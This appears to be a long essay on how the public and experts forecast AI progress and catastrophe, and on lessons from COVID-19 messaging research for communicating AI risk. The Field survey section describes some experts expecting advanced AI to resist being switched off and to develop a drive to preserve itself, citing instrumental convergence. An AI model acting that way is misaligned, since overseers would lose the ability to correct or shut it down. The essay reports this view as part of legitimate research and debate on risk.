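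| Catastrophe by the end of | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

A person's overall estimate is the sum of the figures in the last row, each multiplied by the chance they give its scenario. Ingrid, who puts a 20% chance on rapid progress, gets 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%. Johan, who puts a 60% chance on it, gets 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 2% = 6.8%. His estimate is nearly double hers, although they agree on how dangerous each scenario is. Moving ten percentage points of probability from slow to rapid progress adds 0.8 points to the overall estimate.

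This sum leaves out the panel's moderate scenario. If Ingrid split her remaining 80% into 50% for moderate progress and 30% for slow, and thought moderate progress carried a 5% risk, her total would be 2 + 2.5 + 0.6 = 5.1%. The 2% and 10% are also group medians, so there may be no single expert who holds both. The panel's 23% figure for "rapid" is a forecast of votes, so it can't be used as the chance of that scenario.

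The sum still helps show how much beliefs about pace can explain. With these medians, someone certain of slow progress would estimate 2% and someone certain of rapid progress 10%, so beliefs about pace up to 2030 can account for at most a fivefold difference. In the 2022 tournament, the AI specialists' median for a catastrophe by 2100 was 12%, almost six times the superforecasters' and higher than the panel's figure for rapid progress. The two groups were probably disagreeing about consequences as well as speed, though the comparison is rough because the people and the years differ.

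In their written reasons, the panel's optimists and pessimists agreed that faster AI progress raises the risk because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective rules before a disaster could kill a tenth of humanity, and better data on AI progress wouldn't settle that disagreement.

Imagining rapid AI progress raised the experts' estimates of AI risk but barely changed the risk they assigned to other causes. In that scenario, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% and attributed about 67% of the total risk to AI. With slow progress, AI's share was roughly 30%, which implies a total of 6% or 7%. The risk from everything other than AI is therefore about 5% in both scenarios.

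The experts also expected greater benefits from rapid progress. Tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. In the panel's tenth wave, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected these diseases to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. Someone who becomes convinced that AI is advancing quickly thus has reason to expect both more harm and more good, whereas someone judging AI by a single good or bad feeling would expect more of one and less of the other.

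### What the public expects

The public expects slower progress on concrete milestones than experts do. In the panel's first report, published in November 2025, Murphy and colleagues found that the public's median forecasts implied less progress than the experts' in 71% of comparisons and more in 21%. The median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of American work hours in 2030, while the median member of the public expected 10%. Similarly, 23% of experts but only 6% of the public said AI would have all but mastered FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2030.

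The gap remained in spring 2026, when the panel forecast AI's "time horizon". METR, which evaluates AI models, uses this term for the longest software tasks that AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports when each group expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks 80% of the time. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

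The same survey wave repeated a question from summer 2025 about how much AI will have changed society by 2040. Answers were on a ten-point scale, where 7 is a "technology of the decade" such as credit cards and 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity. Over nine months in which AI improved quickly, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, while the public's rose only from 7.18 to 7.25.

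The public's expectation of slower AI progress is consistent with its lower estimate of a deadly or very costly AI accident by 2050 (35%, against the experts' 62%). In some older surveys, however, the public expected advanced AI sooner than experts did. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* reports that in a 2018 survey of Americans, even respondents with computer science or engineering degrees expected high-level machine intelligence earlier than AI researchers had in a separate survey. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that in 2023 the American public's median forecast was two years until artificial general intelligence (AGI) and five until superintelligence. In Sweden, *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025) found that people who rated their own knowledge of AI higher tended to expect uncontrollable superintelligence slightly later.

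Much of the conflict probably arises because some questions ask about "AGI" and others about specific abilities. "AGI" has no settled meaning, and someone who thinks ChatGPT nearly qualifies can sensibly expect AGI in two years while doubting that AI will do a full day's programming unaided by 2030. The panel used a much stricter definition, under which the system had to outperform nine in ten professionals at nearly all the non-physical tasks in every desk-based occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. Assuming that such a system arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050. The public therefore expects slower progress than experts do on most of the measures that can be checked, though not on every measure.

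### Forecasters' record on AI progress

Experts have also underestimated how fast AI would advance, so their forecasts are an unreliable standard for judging the public's. In July 2025 AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%. Across that result and three benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. The four forecasts are closer to one large error than to four separate ones, because all four results followed from language models improving faster than almost anyone expected.

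The tournament's forecasters also overestimated progress in at least one technology, machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. The median superforecaster predicted that these machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes in 2024, and the median expert predicted 0.60 million. The true figure was about 0.01 million.

Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own as a panel member. By his reckoning, superforecasters and the public were furthest off, while AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. He had forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was more than most panelists expected, but it reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined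 annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

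Some forecasts have instead predicted faster progress than occurred. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, in Todd's view, and events often took up to three times as long as they had said. In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, AI becomes superintelligent within about three years. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who both worked on the scenario, judged in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

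Todd's scoring covers a period that happened to include a burst of progress, and most of the errors concern AI's capabilities and revenue. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on economic growth or employment by now. That matters because some of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe depend on how widely people use it. Still, the panel's rapid scenario is mainly about capability, which forecasters have mostly underestimated. Anyone whose low estimate of catastrophe rests on slow progress therefore has good reason to raise it, though someone who thinks even very capable AI would be controllable has much less reason to.

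Todd attributes part of his own error to misreading growth. He had not fully appreciated that, on a steady trend, a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings.

### Exponential growth bias

Psychologists call this exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate how large a repeatedly doubling quantity will become. *Mathematical modelling of exponential growth as a rich learning environment* illustrates it with algae that double in area every day and cover a whole pond after 60 days. The pond is half covered on day 59, which surprises many people, and less than 1% covered on day 53. A visitor on day 53 who assumed the algae would keep adding the same area each day as they had on average so far would expect full coverage to take another 18 years, when it would actually take seven days.

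The bias matters in an epidemic because people have to accept restrictions while case numbers are still low. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies of Americans conducted in the second half of March 2020, when US cases were doubling about every three days.

In the first study, participants guessed the total number of cases on each of the previous five days. Their guesses rose in nearly a straight line. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so on average they underestimated the growth over the period by 45.7%. Conservatives underestimated it more than liberals did.

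In the second study, a random half of the participants read a three-sentence correction explaining that many people wrongly assume steady growth, and that cases in fact kept doubling every three days. Their guesses followed the true curve more closely than the control group's, and they supported social distancing more (p = 0.019, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 2% of the time).

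In the third study, all participants learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then estimated the number 15 days later. The control group estimated it directly. The others first estimated the number after 3, 6, 9 and 12 days, one doubling at a time. Their final estimates were 173% higher than the control group's, and they supported distancing and a lockdown more (p = 0.024). Both groups had the same facts, so the difference came from estimating in steps.

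Lammers and colleagues give p-values for the gains in support but not their size, so the gains could be small. Jäckle and Ettensperger repeated the third study with 124 German students in November 2020 (*Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, 2021). These students should have been hard to mislead, because they had heard about exponential growth in the news for months and had recently studied mathematics at school. The step-by-step group still gave estimates 142% higher than the control group's. It also approved more of limits on social contact (p = 0.037). Its approval of closing restaurants and requiring masks was almost the same as the control group's, and its greater approval of hybrid teaching could easily have been chance. With four measures tested, there was up to a 19% chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% threshold by luck, so this is modest support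 for the original finding.

Jäckle and Ettensperger also re-examined the original data and suspect that 10 to 15% of the American participants clicked at random or didn't read the questions. Careless answers to a question like this tend to be far too high, which would inflate the average.

The German students learned that the United States had about 50,000 confirmed COVID-19 cases on 25 March 2020, twice as many as three days earlier, and estimated the figure for 9 April. If cases had kept doubling every three days, there would have been 1.6 million (50,000 × 32). The actual count was below 500,000, because growth slowed as Americans stayed at home. A student who did the arithmetic perfectly would have given an estimate more than three times too high. This error matters little in a pandemic, because the purpose of the calculation is to show what happens if nobody acts. But learning to extrapolate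 a doubling is a different skill from knowing how long the doubling will last.

### Whether the correction suits AI

AI progress has no measure like the daily COVID-19 case counts of March 2020, when people broadly agreed on what a case was and twice as many cases meant roughly twice as many people falling ill. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) warns that society misunderstands exponential growth in AI, and collects several quantities that grow exponentially, each with its own doubling time. It assumes that capabilities double every seven months and projects that AI will be roughly 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4 by 2030. The arithmetic is correct, since about twelve doublings fit into seven years, but it is hard to say what 5,000 times more capable means. Seven months is the doubling time that METR reported in 2025 for the length of tasks AI can complete,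 and nobody knows whether an AI that can do a month's work unaided is twice as dangerous as one that can do two weeks' work.

Researchers also dispute whether the growth is exponential. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted METR's data with an S-shaped curve, which looks exponential at first and then flattens. They estimated in February 2026 that growth had already begun to slow. They offered no forecast and aimed only to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are. Later results have counted against their estimate. In April, the longest tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time took a person about an hour and a half, and on 8 May METR reported a model that reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. One model is a small test, and the curve could still flatten later, but someone who had seen only the S-shaped curve in February would have been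 misled.

It also isn't clear that exponential growth bias is what holds down people's forecasts of AI. Respondents in the panel's eighth wave gave forecasts for both the end of 2026 and the arrival of eight-hour tasks, which allows a rough check. The middle rows of this table extend each group's 2026 forecast in two ways, by adding the same number of hours each period or by multiplying by the same factor.

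| | Superforecasters | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median forecast for the end of 2026 | 3.5 hours | 3.4 hours | 3 hours |
| Eight hours if growth adds | 2028 | 2028 | 2029 |
| Eight hours if growth multiplies | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 |
| Median forecast for eight hours | 2028 | 2030 | 2037 |

People with exponential growth bias project growth as a straight line, which would have led the public to answer 2029, but their answer was 2037. The superforecasters' answer fits a straight line. The experts and the public must have either expected progress to slow down even more than a straight line implies or answered the two questions without comparing them. Explaining how doubling works might bring the public's date forward a little, but most of the gap seems to come from doubt that the trend will continue, which the explanation wouldn't resolve.

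Even a successful correction would have a limited effect on estimates of catastrophe. If it raised the probability someone assigns to rapid progress from 20% to 60%, their estimate of catastrophe would rise by only 3.2 percentage points under the two-scenario sum.

No published experiment appears to have tested how seeing data on AI progress affects people's estimates of catastrophe. In the closest study, which was about job worries, Menon and Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults and told some of them that human-level AI could arrive soon. Those who read about the rapid development of AI expected automation somewhat sooner, but their views on policy hardly changed, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*. ScienceBlog reports that a forecast of human-level AI in 2060 made people more worried about losing their jobs within the next decade than a forecast of 2026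 did. The researchers suspect that many participants didn't believe the earlier date.

Menon and Zhang's participants read somebody else's conclusion, whereas Lammers's worked out the number themselves from a count they had little reason to doubt. An AI study closer to Lammers's would show people METR's past measurements and have them extend the series step by step. It would then ask them for the chance of rapid progress, the chance of catastrophe if progress is rapid, and the chance of catastrophe if it isn't. If only the estimate of rapid progress changed, the lesson would have worked as intended. If both catastrophe estimates also rose, the exercise would probably have frightened people as well as informed them.

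## Telling people what experts think

Many of Menon and Zhang's participants seem not to have believed the early date they read for human-level AI. Health authorities had an advantage in the pandemic, because people in many countries say they strongly trust doctors. Researchers therefore tested whether telling the public what doctors and epidemiologists thought about COVID-19 would change what people believed and did. Campaigners use the same tactic when they cite AI scientists' warnings, but those scientists disagree far more than doctors did about the vaccines.

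### Agreement among doctors

A consensus message states what share of the relevant experts hold a view. *Highlighting consensus among medical scientists increases public support for vaccines* (2015) was an early test of such messages about vaccination. Americans who read how widely medical scientists agree then perceived more agreement, viewed vaccines more favourably and saw less risk in them. The researchers called perceived agreement a "gateway" belief because changing it seemed to change the others. Their sample was fairly small and didn't represent the American public.

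*Communicating doctors' consensus persistently increases COVID-19 vaccinations* (Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues, 2022) followed people for long enough to see whether they got vaccinated. In February 2021 the Czech Medical Chamber, which every doctor in the country must join, asked its members about the vaccines. Of the 9,650 who answered, 89% trusted the approved vaccines and 90% had taken one or intended to. Only 24% of the doctors contacted replied, so those who did could have been unusually enthusiastic about the vaccines. But when the vaccines became available, 88% of Czech doctors took one, although the law didn't require it.

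Among 2,101 Czech adults, however, the average guess was that 61% of doctors trusted the vaccines, and the most common guess was 50%. Some people who said 50% may have meant that they didn't know, but 88% of the sample guessed too low. Bartoš and colleagues suspect that journalists are partly responsible, because they often give both sides of an argument equal time without saying how many experts are on each.

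In March 2021 the researchers showed a random half of these adults three charts of the doctors' answers. Two weeks later, this group's average guess about doctors' trust was 5 percentage points higher than the control group's, which closed only about a fifth of the gap between the public's guess and the truth. But by July, when every adult could get a vaccine, people who had seen the charts were about 4 points more likely to have had at least one dose. The estimate is 3.5 points with the statistical controls the researchers chose in advance, and 4.4 points with controls an algorithm chose, which adjust for the chart group having started out slightly less vaccinated and more pessimistic about doctors' views. Since 25 to 30% of the control group stayed unvaccinated, the charts reduced the number of unvaccinated people by about 13 to 16%.

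The difference was still there at the end of November, almost nine months after people saw the charts. Vaccination can't be undone, so this shows only that the control group never caught up, even during a severe wave of infections that month. Better evidence of a lasting change in people's views is that the message group was also about 4 points more likely to want a booster in September and November. Bartoš and colleagues think the effect lasted because the message reduced a complicated subject to one memorable fact.

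People reported their own vaccinations, and some might have lied to please the researchers. So a different survey company asked the same people again, and only two contradicted their earlier claim to have been vaccinated. The researchers also asked for details from official vaccination certificates, and the message group was as willing and able to supply them as the control group.

Other trials of consensus messages have been less encouraging. *Strong correlational but no causal evidence* reports studies from December 2021, which found that people who perceive more scientific agreement support vaccination more, but found no evidence that one causes the other. The timing may explain the difference. By then, most people still unvaccinated in rich countries had been turning the vaccine down for months, whereas the Czech charts reached people before most of them could decide.

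The effect on climate beliefs is also modest. In an experiment with 10,527 people in 27 countries, a message about scientists' agreement that humans cause climate change reduced people's misperceptions of what scientists think by 0.47 standard deviations (a standard deviation is roughly how far a typical answer lies from the average). It changed people's own beliefs about climate change by at most 0.10 standard deviations and did not directly raise support for public action. Changing what people think experts believe is thus much easier than changing what they believe themselves. The Czech effect on vaccination may be unusually large because people had one easy, free step to take, and their own doctor's opinion was obviously relevant to it.

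### Expert numbers

Authorities can also tell people how large experts think a danger is. Akesson, Ashworth-Hayes and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Fatalism, Beliefs, and Behaviors During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, an online experiment with 3,610 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. They randomly assigned participants to see the high end of experts' estimates of how infectious the virus was, the low end, or neither.

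Participants thought the virus was far more infectious and deadly than experts did. Seeing the experts' figures moved their beliefs part of the way towards those figures. But people who came to believe that the virus was more infectious were less willing to keep their distance from others, the opposite of what most health officials would expect. Akesson and colleagues call this the fatalism effect.

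An example shows how a sensible person could react this way. Suppose Elena normally has 30 close contacts a month and could cut them to 10 by staying at home more. If each contact carries a 2% chance of infection, her chance of catching the virus in a month is 1 − 0.98^30, or about 45%. With 10 contacts it is 1 − 0.98^10, or 18%. Staying at home lowers her risk by 27 percentage points, which may well be worth the boredom. Now suppose she thinks each contact carries a 30% chance. Her monthly risk is then nearly 100% with 30 contacts and 97% with 10. Staying at home lowers it by only 3 points, so she may reasonably decide to keep seeing her friends.

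The effect depends on people's initial estimate of the risk. If Elena thought that each contact carried a 0.1% chance of infection, staying at home would lower her risk by only 2 points, so learning that the virus was more infectious would give her more reason to be careful. People become fatalistic only once they believe a danger is close to unavoidable, which is more likely if they have overestimated it. The calculation also leaves out the risk to other people, and someone who mainly wants to avoid infecting a frail parent might become more careful as the virus seems more infectious. The experiment measured intentions, not behaviour.

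For AI, this means that a higher estimate of catastrophe need not make people more willing to act, because their willingness depends heavily on whether they think anything can be done. Someone who thinks disaster is 95% likely whatever anyone does has little reason to write to a legislator, while someone who thinks it is 10% likely and preventable has good reason to.

### Uncertainty and drawbacks

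Experts often don't know a number precisely, and many worry that admitting this will reduce the public's trust in them. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people, and a fifth on the BBC News website, that tested whether it does.

In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. Everyone who read about unemployment saw an estimate that 1,484,000 people were out of work. One group also saw a range from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. Another read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. The average ratings across all three subjects, on seven-point scales, were as follows.

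| | No uncertainty mentioned | Range in numbers | Uncertainty in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the figure seems | 4.14 | 4.78 | 5.82 |
| Trust in the figure | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the report's writers | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

The range made the figure seem less certain but barely affected trust. The vague sentence lowered trust in the figure by a full point and slightly damaged the reputation of the people who wrote the report. Across the four experiments, the range lowered trust in the figure by 0.15 standard deviations and the sentence lowered it by 0.55. The pattern was the same for migration statistics, which divide the British public, and people reacted to the uncertainty in much the same way whether or not they disliked immigration. On the BBC site, readers who saw an unemployment rate of 3.9% with a range of 3.7 to 4.1% thought it less certain than other readers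 did, but they trusted it and the statisticians just as much.

A lower rating is sometimes justified. Someone who assumed that officials count every unemployed person should trust the figure a bit less on learning that it is an estimate. But people seem to be poor at judging how much less. In the second experiment, halving or doubling the width of the range made no clear difference to how uncertain the figure seemed.

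The same pattern appeared in the pandemic. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports research in which 10,519 people saw COVID-19 statistics with or without a range. The range may have lowered trust in the number slightly, but it had no effect on trust in the source.

Admitting a drawback is harder than admitting uncertainty, because the drawback may be a good reason to refuse what the authorities recommend. In *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance*, Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021) compared open and vague descriptions of a vaccine in experiments with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. People who read an open description of a vaccine's negative features were less willing to take it but trusted the health authorities more. Vague reassurance did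 not increase acceptance, and it reduced trust and led more people to endorse conspiracy theories.

Petersen argues in Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects* that a doctor can discuss a side effect with people who hesitate because of it and explain why the vaccine may still be worth having, but that there is no particular fact to discuss with people who suspect somebody is hiding something. He also argues that trust will make people more willing to accept the next vaccine. This is plausible, but the reported results cover only the time of the experiment, so they don't show that the trust gained by openness later makes up for the acceptance lost.

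Some people who refused the vaccines say officials' vagueness was one of their reasons. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a survey of 763 vaccine-hesitant people, of whom almost 35% said communication from scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Of those, about 61% felt important information was missing, including information on harms and uncertainties. People don't always know what changed their minds, and those who already distrust the government have an obvious reason to blame it.

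Openness doesn't always reduce acceptance. In an experiment with 2,097 people in Britain, detailed information about the COVID-19 vaccines, including clinical trial results, did not significantly change people's worries about side effects or their intention to get vaccinated. In a British trial from April 2021, summarised by the Harvard School of Public Health, people found a balanced message about the vaccines no less trustworthy than a persuasive one, and those with neutral or negative views of the vaccine found it slightly more trustworthy. A second study, on nuclear power, had similar results. The loss of acceptance that Petersen's team found probably comes from drawing attention to a particular drawback.

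### What AI experts agree on

A consensus message about AI needs a survey of AI experts like the one of Czech doctors. The nearest equivalent is *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025). Field emailed 1,090 people who had published in machine learning or had at least a year of experience in it, and 111 replied. About two-thirds of the respondents were academic researchers, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers, mostly from one fellowship programme.

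Of these experts, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. These figures add up to 121%, so at least a fifth of the experts must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, just as an aircraft engineer can think that passengers worry too much about crashes and still want every engineer to worry about them.

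The 78% included academics and people in industry as well as safety researchers. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), academics averaged 3.95 on whether researchers should be concerned, and people in industry averaged 3.71. The groups differed much more on whether the risks are overstated, with safety researchers averaging 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57.

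Field describes two camps of experts. One sees AI as a controllable tool and tends to think that future AI will have no goals of its own, that people can always switch it off, and that the risks are overstated. The other sees advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent and expects it to develop a drive to preserve itself. The division is probably less sharp than this suggests. Field counted two beliefs as linked if their correlation was at least 0.25. At that level, one belief explains only about 6% of the variation in the other, so plenty of experts must hold some beliefs from each camp.

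The least worried experts were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety research. One such idea is instrumental convergence, which holds that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. In the whole sample, 63% had never heard of it or knew little more than the name. Field concludes that communication should start by explaining such concepts. This might help, but people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject, so the worry may often have come first.

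A journalist who wants to show both sides might instead quote two well-known scientists. Field mentions Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. An audience that hears only from these two could easily conclude that researchers are evenly split between these views. This kind of balance hid broad agreement about the vaccines, whereas for AI it would hide the fact that most researchers' estimates are well away from both extremes.

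### Agreeing on a priority

The best-known attempt to show agreement among AI experts is a one-sentence statement from May 2023, which many leading AI scientists and company heads signed. It reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

The statement gives no probability of extinction. A scientist who puts the chance at 90% could sign it, and so could one who puts it at 1%, since a 1% chance of killing 8 billion people is equivalent to 80 million expected deaths. This is why so many people could agree on it, but readers may take a long list of famous signatories to mean that scientists think extinction is likely. The list also doesn't show what share of AI researchers would have signed if asked, which a consensus message needs.

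When pollsters put the statement to Americans, 59% agreed and 26% disagreed. They then asked a new sample to explain their answers. In that sample 31% disagreed, and the pollsters sorted their replies, some of which touched on several themes, by theme.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
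| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable enough to do such harm | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

The most common objection was to AI's place in the ranking. Many people said that nuclear war or pandemics were worse, and others brought up climate change, which the statement doesn't mention. Among disagreeing respondents younger than the median age, 43.3% said that other problems mattered more, compared with 27.8% of the older ones. Only about 7% of the whole sample (23.4% of the 31% who disagreed) gave as a reason that AI would not cause extinction. The others who disagreed may have thought extinction anywhere from very unlikely to fairly likely. Some of them might support measures to make AI safer if they weren't asked to rank AI beside nuclear war.

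People can also invent reasons after reaching a conclusion, so answering an objection may not change their minds. Adding climate change to the list might win over some of the younger objectors but put off people who dislike hearing about it. A survey experiment with two versions of the statement could show which effect is larger.

Some AI researchers object for a similar reason. Van Erven, who regretted taking part in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, told Scientific American that some people use vague talk of extinction as a smokescreen to draw attention away from "mundane but much more urgent issues". He and the younger Americans may have very different ideas about how AI works, but they make the same complaint about priorities.

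### Telling people what AI researchers estimate

A message about probability is riskier for a campaigner because it can lower people's estimates as well as raise them. The closest thing to a test of this is an informal poll by AI Impacts, *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. About 570 Americans took part over four rounds, 500 of them in the largest. They estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity, read one of eleven short arguments, and then estimated again.

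In the largest round, 20% of people raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% left them unchanged. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points. The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising estimates, worse even than a control argument about AI contributing to music production. AI Impacts called this surprising, because people who worry about AI often point to what experts think.

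A commenter on the post suggested a simple explanation. The argument gave 5% as an example of the chance that experts put on human extinction, but across the polls participants' median starting estimate was 11% and their mean was 24%. Suppose that people give the expert figure a weight of 30% and their own a weight of 70%. Someone who began at 11% would move to 0.7 × 11 + 0.3 × 5 = 9.2%, someone who began at 50% would drop to 36.5%, and someone who began at 1% would rise to 2.2%. The group's mean would fall from 24% to 18.3% because people had taken the experts' view into account.

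The Czech charts had the opposite effect because nearly everyone had initially underestimated how much doctors trusted the vaccine. The few people who had overestimated doctors' trust showed no systematic rise in vaccination, although the researchers call that comparison tentative.

The poll is weak evidence. With 500 people and eleven arguments, each argument had about 45 readers. Roughly nine of them would have raised their estimate and seven would have lowered it, so a few different answers could change the ranking. But the direction makes sense, and it means the effect of an expert figure depends on how researchers ask the question beforehand. The same 5% that would lower the median estimate in this poll would raise the median of the college graduates who said 2% in 2022, and raise it much more if they had been thinking in terms of 1 in 30 million. Experts think a deadly or very costly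 AI accident by 2050 is much more likely than the public does, so an expert figure for that would probably raise the public's estimate.

The other AI experiments with consensus messages are about AI's benefits. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI*, published in February 2026, reports two preregistered experiments in which messages about scientists' agreement led people to perceive more agreement. Perceiving more agreement was associated with more favourable beliefs, more hope and more support for AI research, so the messages affected support indirectly. An AI company can therefore use a consensus message as easily as a campaigner can, and the same person could hear both.

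### An honest message about AI

An honest message would have to separate agreement about priority from estimates of probability. It could say that in a 2025 survey, 78% of AI experts agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% thought that people generally overstate them. It could also say that in a 2023 survey of published AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control was 5%, and that many gave much higher or lower figures. It should add that only 10% of those invited answered the first survey and 15% the second. The Czech researchers could check their doctors' answers against what doctors did when the vaccine arrived, but nobody can check AI researchers' answers that way.

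The experiments by van der Bles and colleagues suggest giving the spread of opinion in numbers, since a vague phrase such as "experts are unsure" would reduce trust more. For example, the AI specialists in the 2022 tournament put the chance of AI extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. Statisticians calculate an official range for unemployment so that it will usually contain the true figure, but the true chance of extinction could easily lie outside the middle half of the specialists' guesses. The top of the AI range is also 48 times its bottom, compared with about 1.1 times for the British unemployment range. People in the experiments hardly noticed when a range doubled in width, so many would probably miss this difference unless they were told outright that the AI figures are much less reliable than official statistics.

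Including the 43% would be like disclosing a side effect. If people react as they did in the experiments by Petersen and colleagues, they will be less worried about AI than if they had heard only the 78%, but they will trust the messenger more. A campaigner may think the added trust isn't worth the reduced worry, but an opponent can find the 43% in minutes because it comes from the same survey as the 78%, and someone who first hears it from the opponent has good reason to wonder what else the campaigner left out.

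## Who delivers the message

Few people who read that the median AI researcher gives a 5% chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control can check whether the researchers are right. They can more easily judge the researchers, or whoever is quoting them. *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues* (Larsen, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) summarises earlier studies, which found that the quality of an argument seldom decides whether it persuades, because many people avoid the effort of weighing it and rely instead on shortcuts such as how credible the source seems.

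It is often sensible to judge a message by who delivers it, because the same statement can be strong evidence or none, depending on the speaker's competence and motives. Suppose Omar thinks there is a 30% chance that his car needs new brakes, and a mechanic tells him that it does. A skilled and honest mechanic would say so 95% of the time if the brakes were worn and 5% of the time if they were fine, so Omar should raise his estimate to 0.285 / (0.285 + 0.035), or 89%. A mechanic on commission might also say so 60% of the time when the brakes were fine, in which case Omar should raise it only to 0.285 / (0.285 + 0.42), or 40%. If the mechanic can't tell worn brakes from sound ones, Omar should stay at 30%.

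Motives are hard to see, so people often judge them by group. Someone who shares Omar's politics or religion seems more likely to want what he wants. Shared identity can far outweigh competence. In August and September 2021, Larsen's team asked 387 unvaccinated Republicans whose advice about the COVID-19 vaccine they had a great deal of confidence in. Donald Trump came first at 40%, ahead of their own doctor at 23% and the scientific community at 11%. In the spring, the figures had been 39% for Trump and 35% for their doctor. Confidence in doctors may have fallen partly because people who trusted their doctors got vaccinated and so were no longer in the unvaccinated group.

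### Party leaders and the vaccine

Pink and colleagues (2021), in *Elite party cues increase vaccination intentions among Republicans*, showed unvaccinated Republicans an endorsement of the vaccine by Republican leaders, one by Democratic leaders, or neutral material. Vaccination intentions were 5.7% higher after the Republican endorsement than after the neutral material, and 7.0% higher than after the Democratic endorsement. The Democratic endorsement therefore lowered intentions by only about 1%, but it made people less likely to say they would encourage others to get vaccinated.

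Participants who saw the Republican endorsement also believed more strongly that Republican politicians wanted them to get vaccinated, and this belief statistically accounted for the gain. This is consistent with participants following their party's lead, but they may instead have warmed to the vaccine first and then assumed their leaders favoured it.

*Effects of political versus expert messaging on vaccination intentions of Trump voters* (Robertson, Bentele and colleagues, 2021) tested advice from focus groups that the best way to reach Republicans was to have a public health expert give them five facts. The 387 unvaccinated Trump voters in the experiment saw either an expert's facts, a video of Trump endorsing the vaccine, or neither. Those who saw Trump were 85% more likely than the control group to answer "yes" rather than "no" when asked if they intended to get vaccinated. This is a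 relative increase, so the change in percentage points may be much smaller. If the chance of a "yes" had been 10%, for example, an 85% increase would make it 18.5%. The estimate is also imprecise because each group had only about 130 people.

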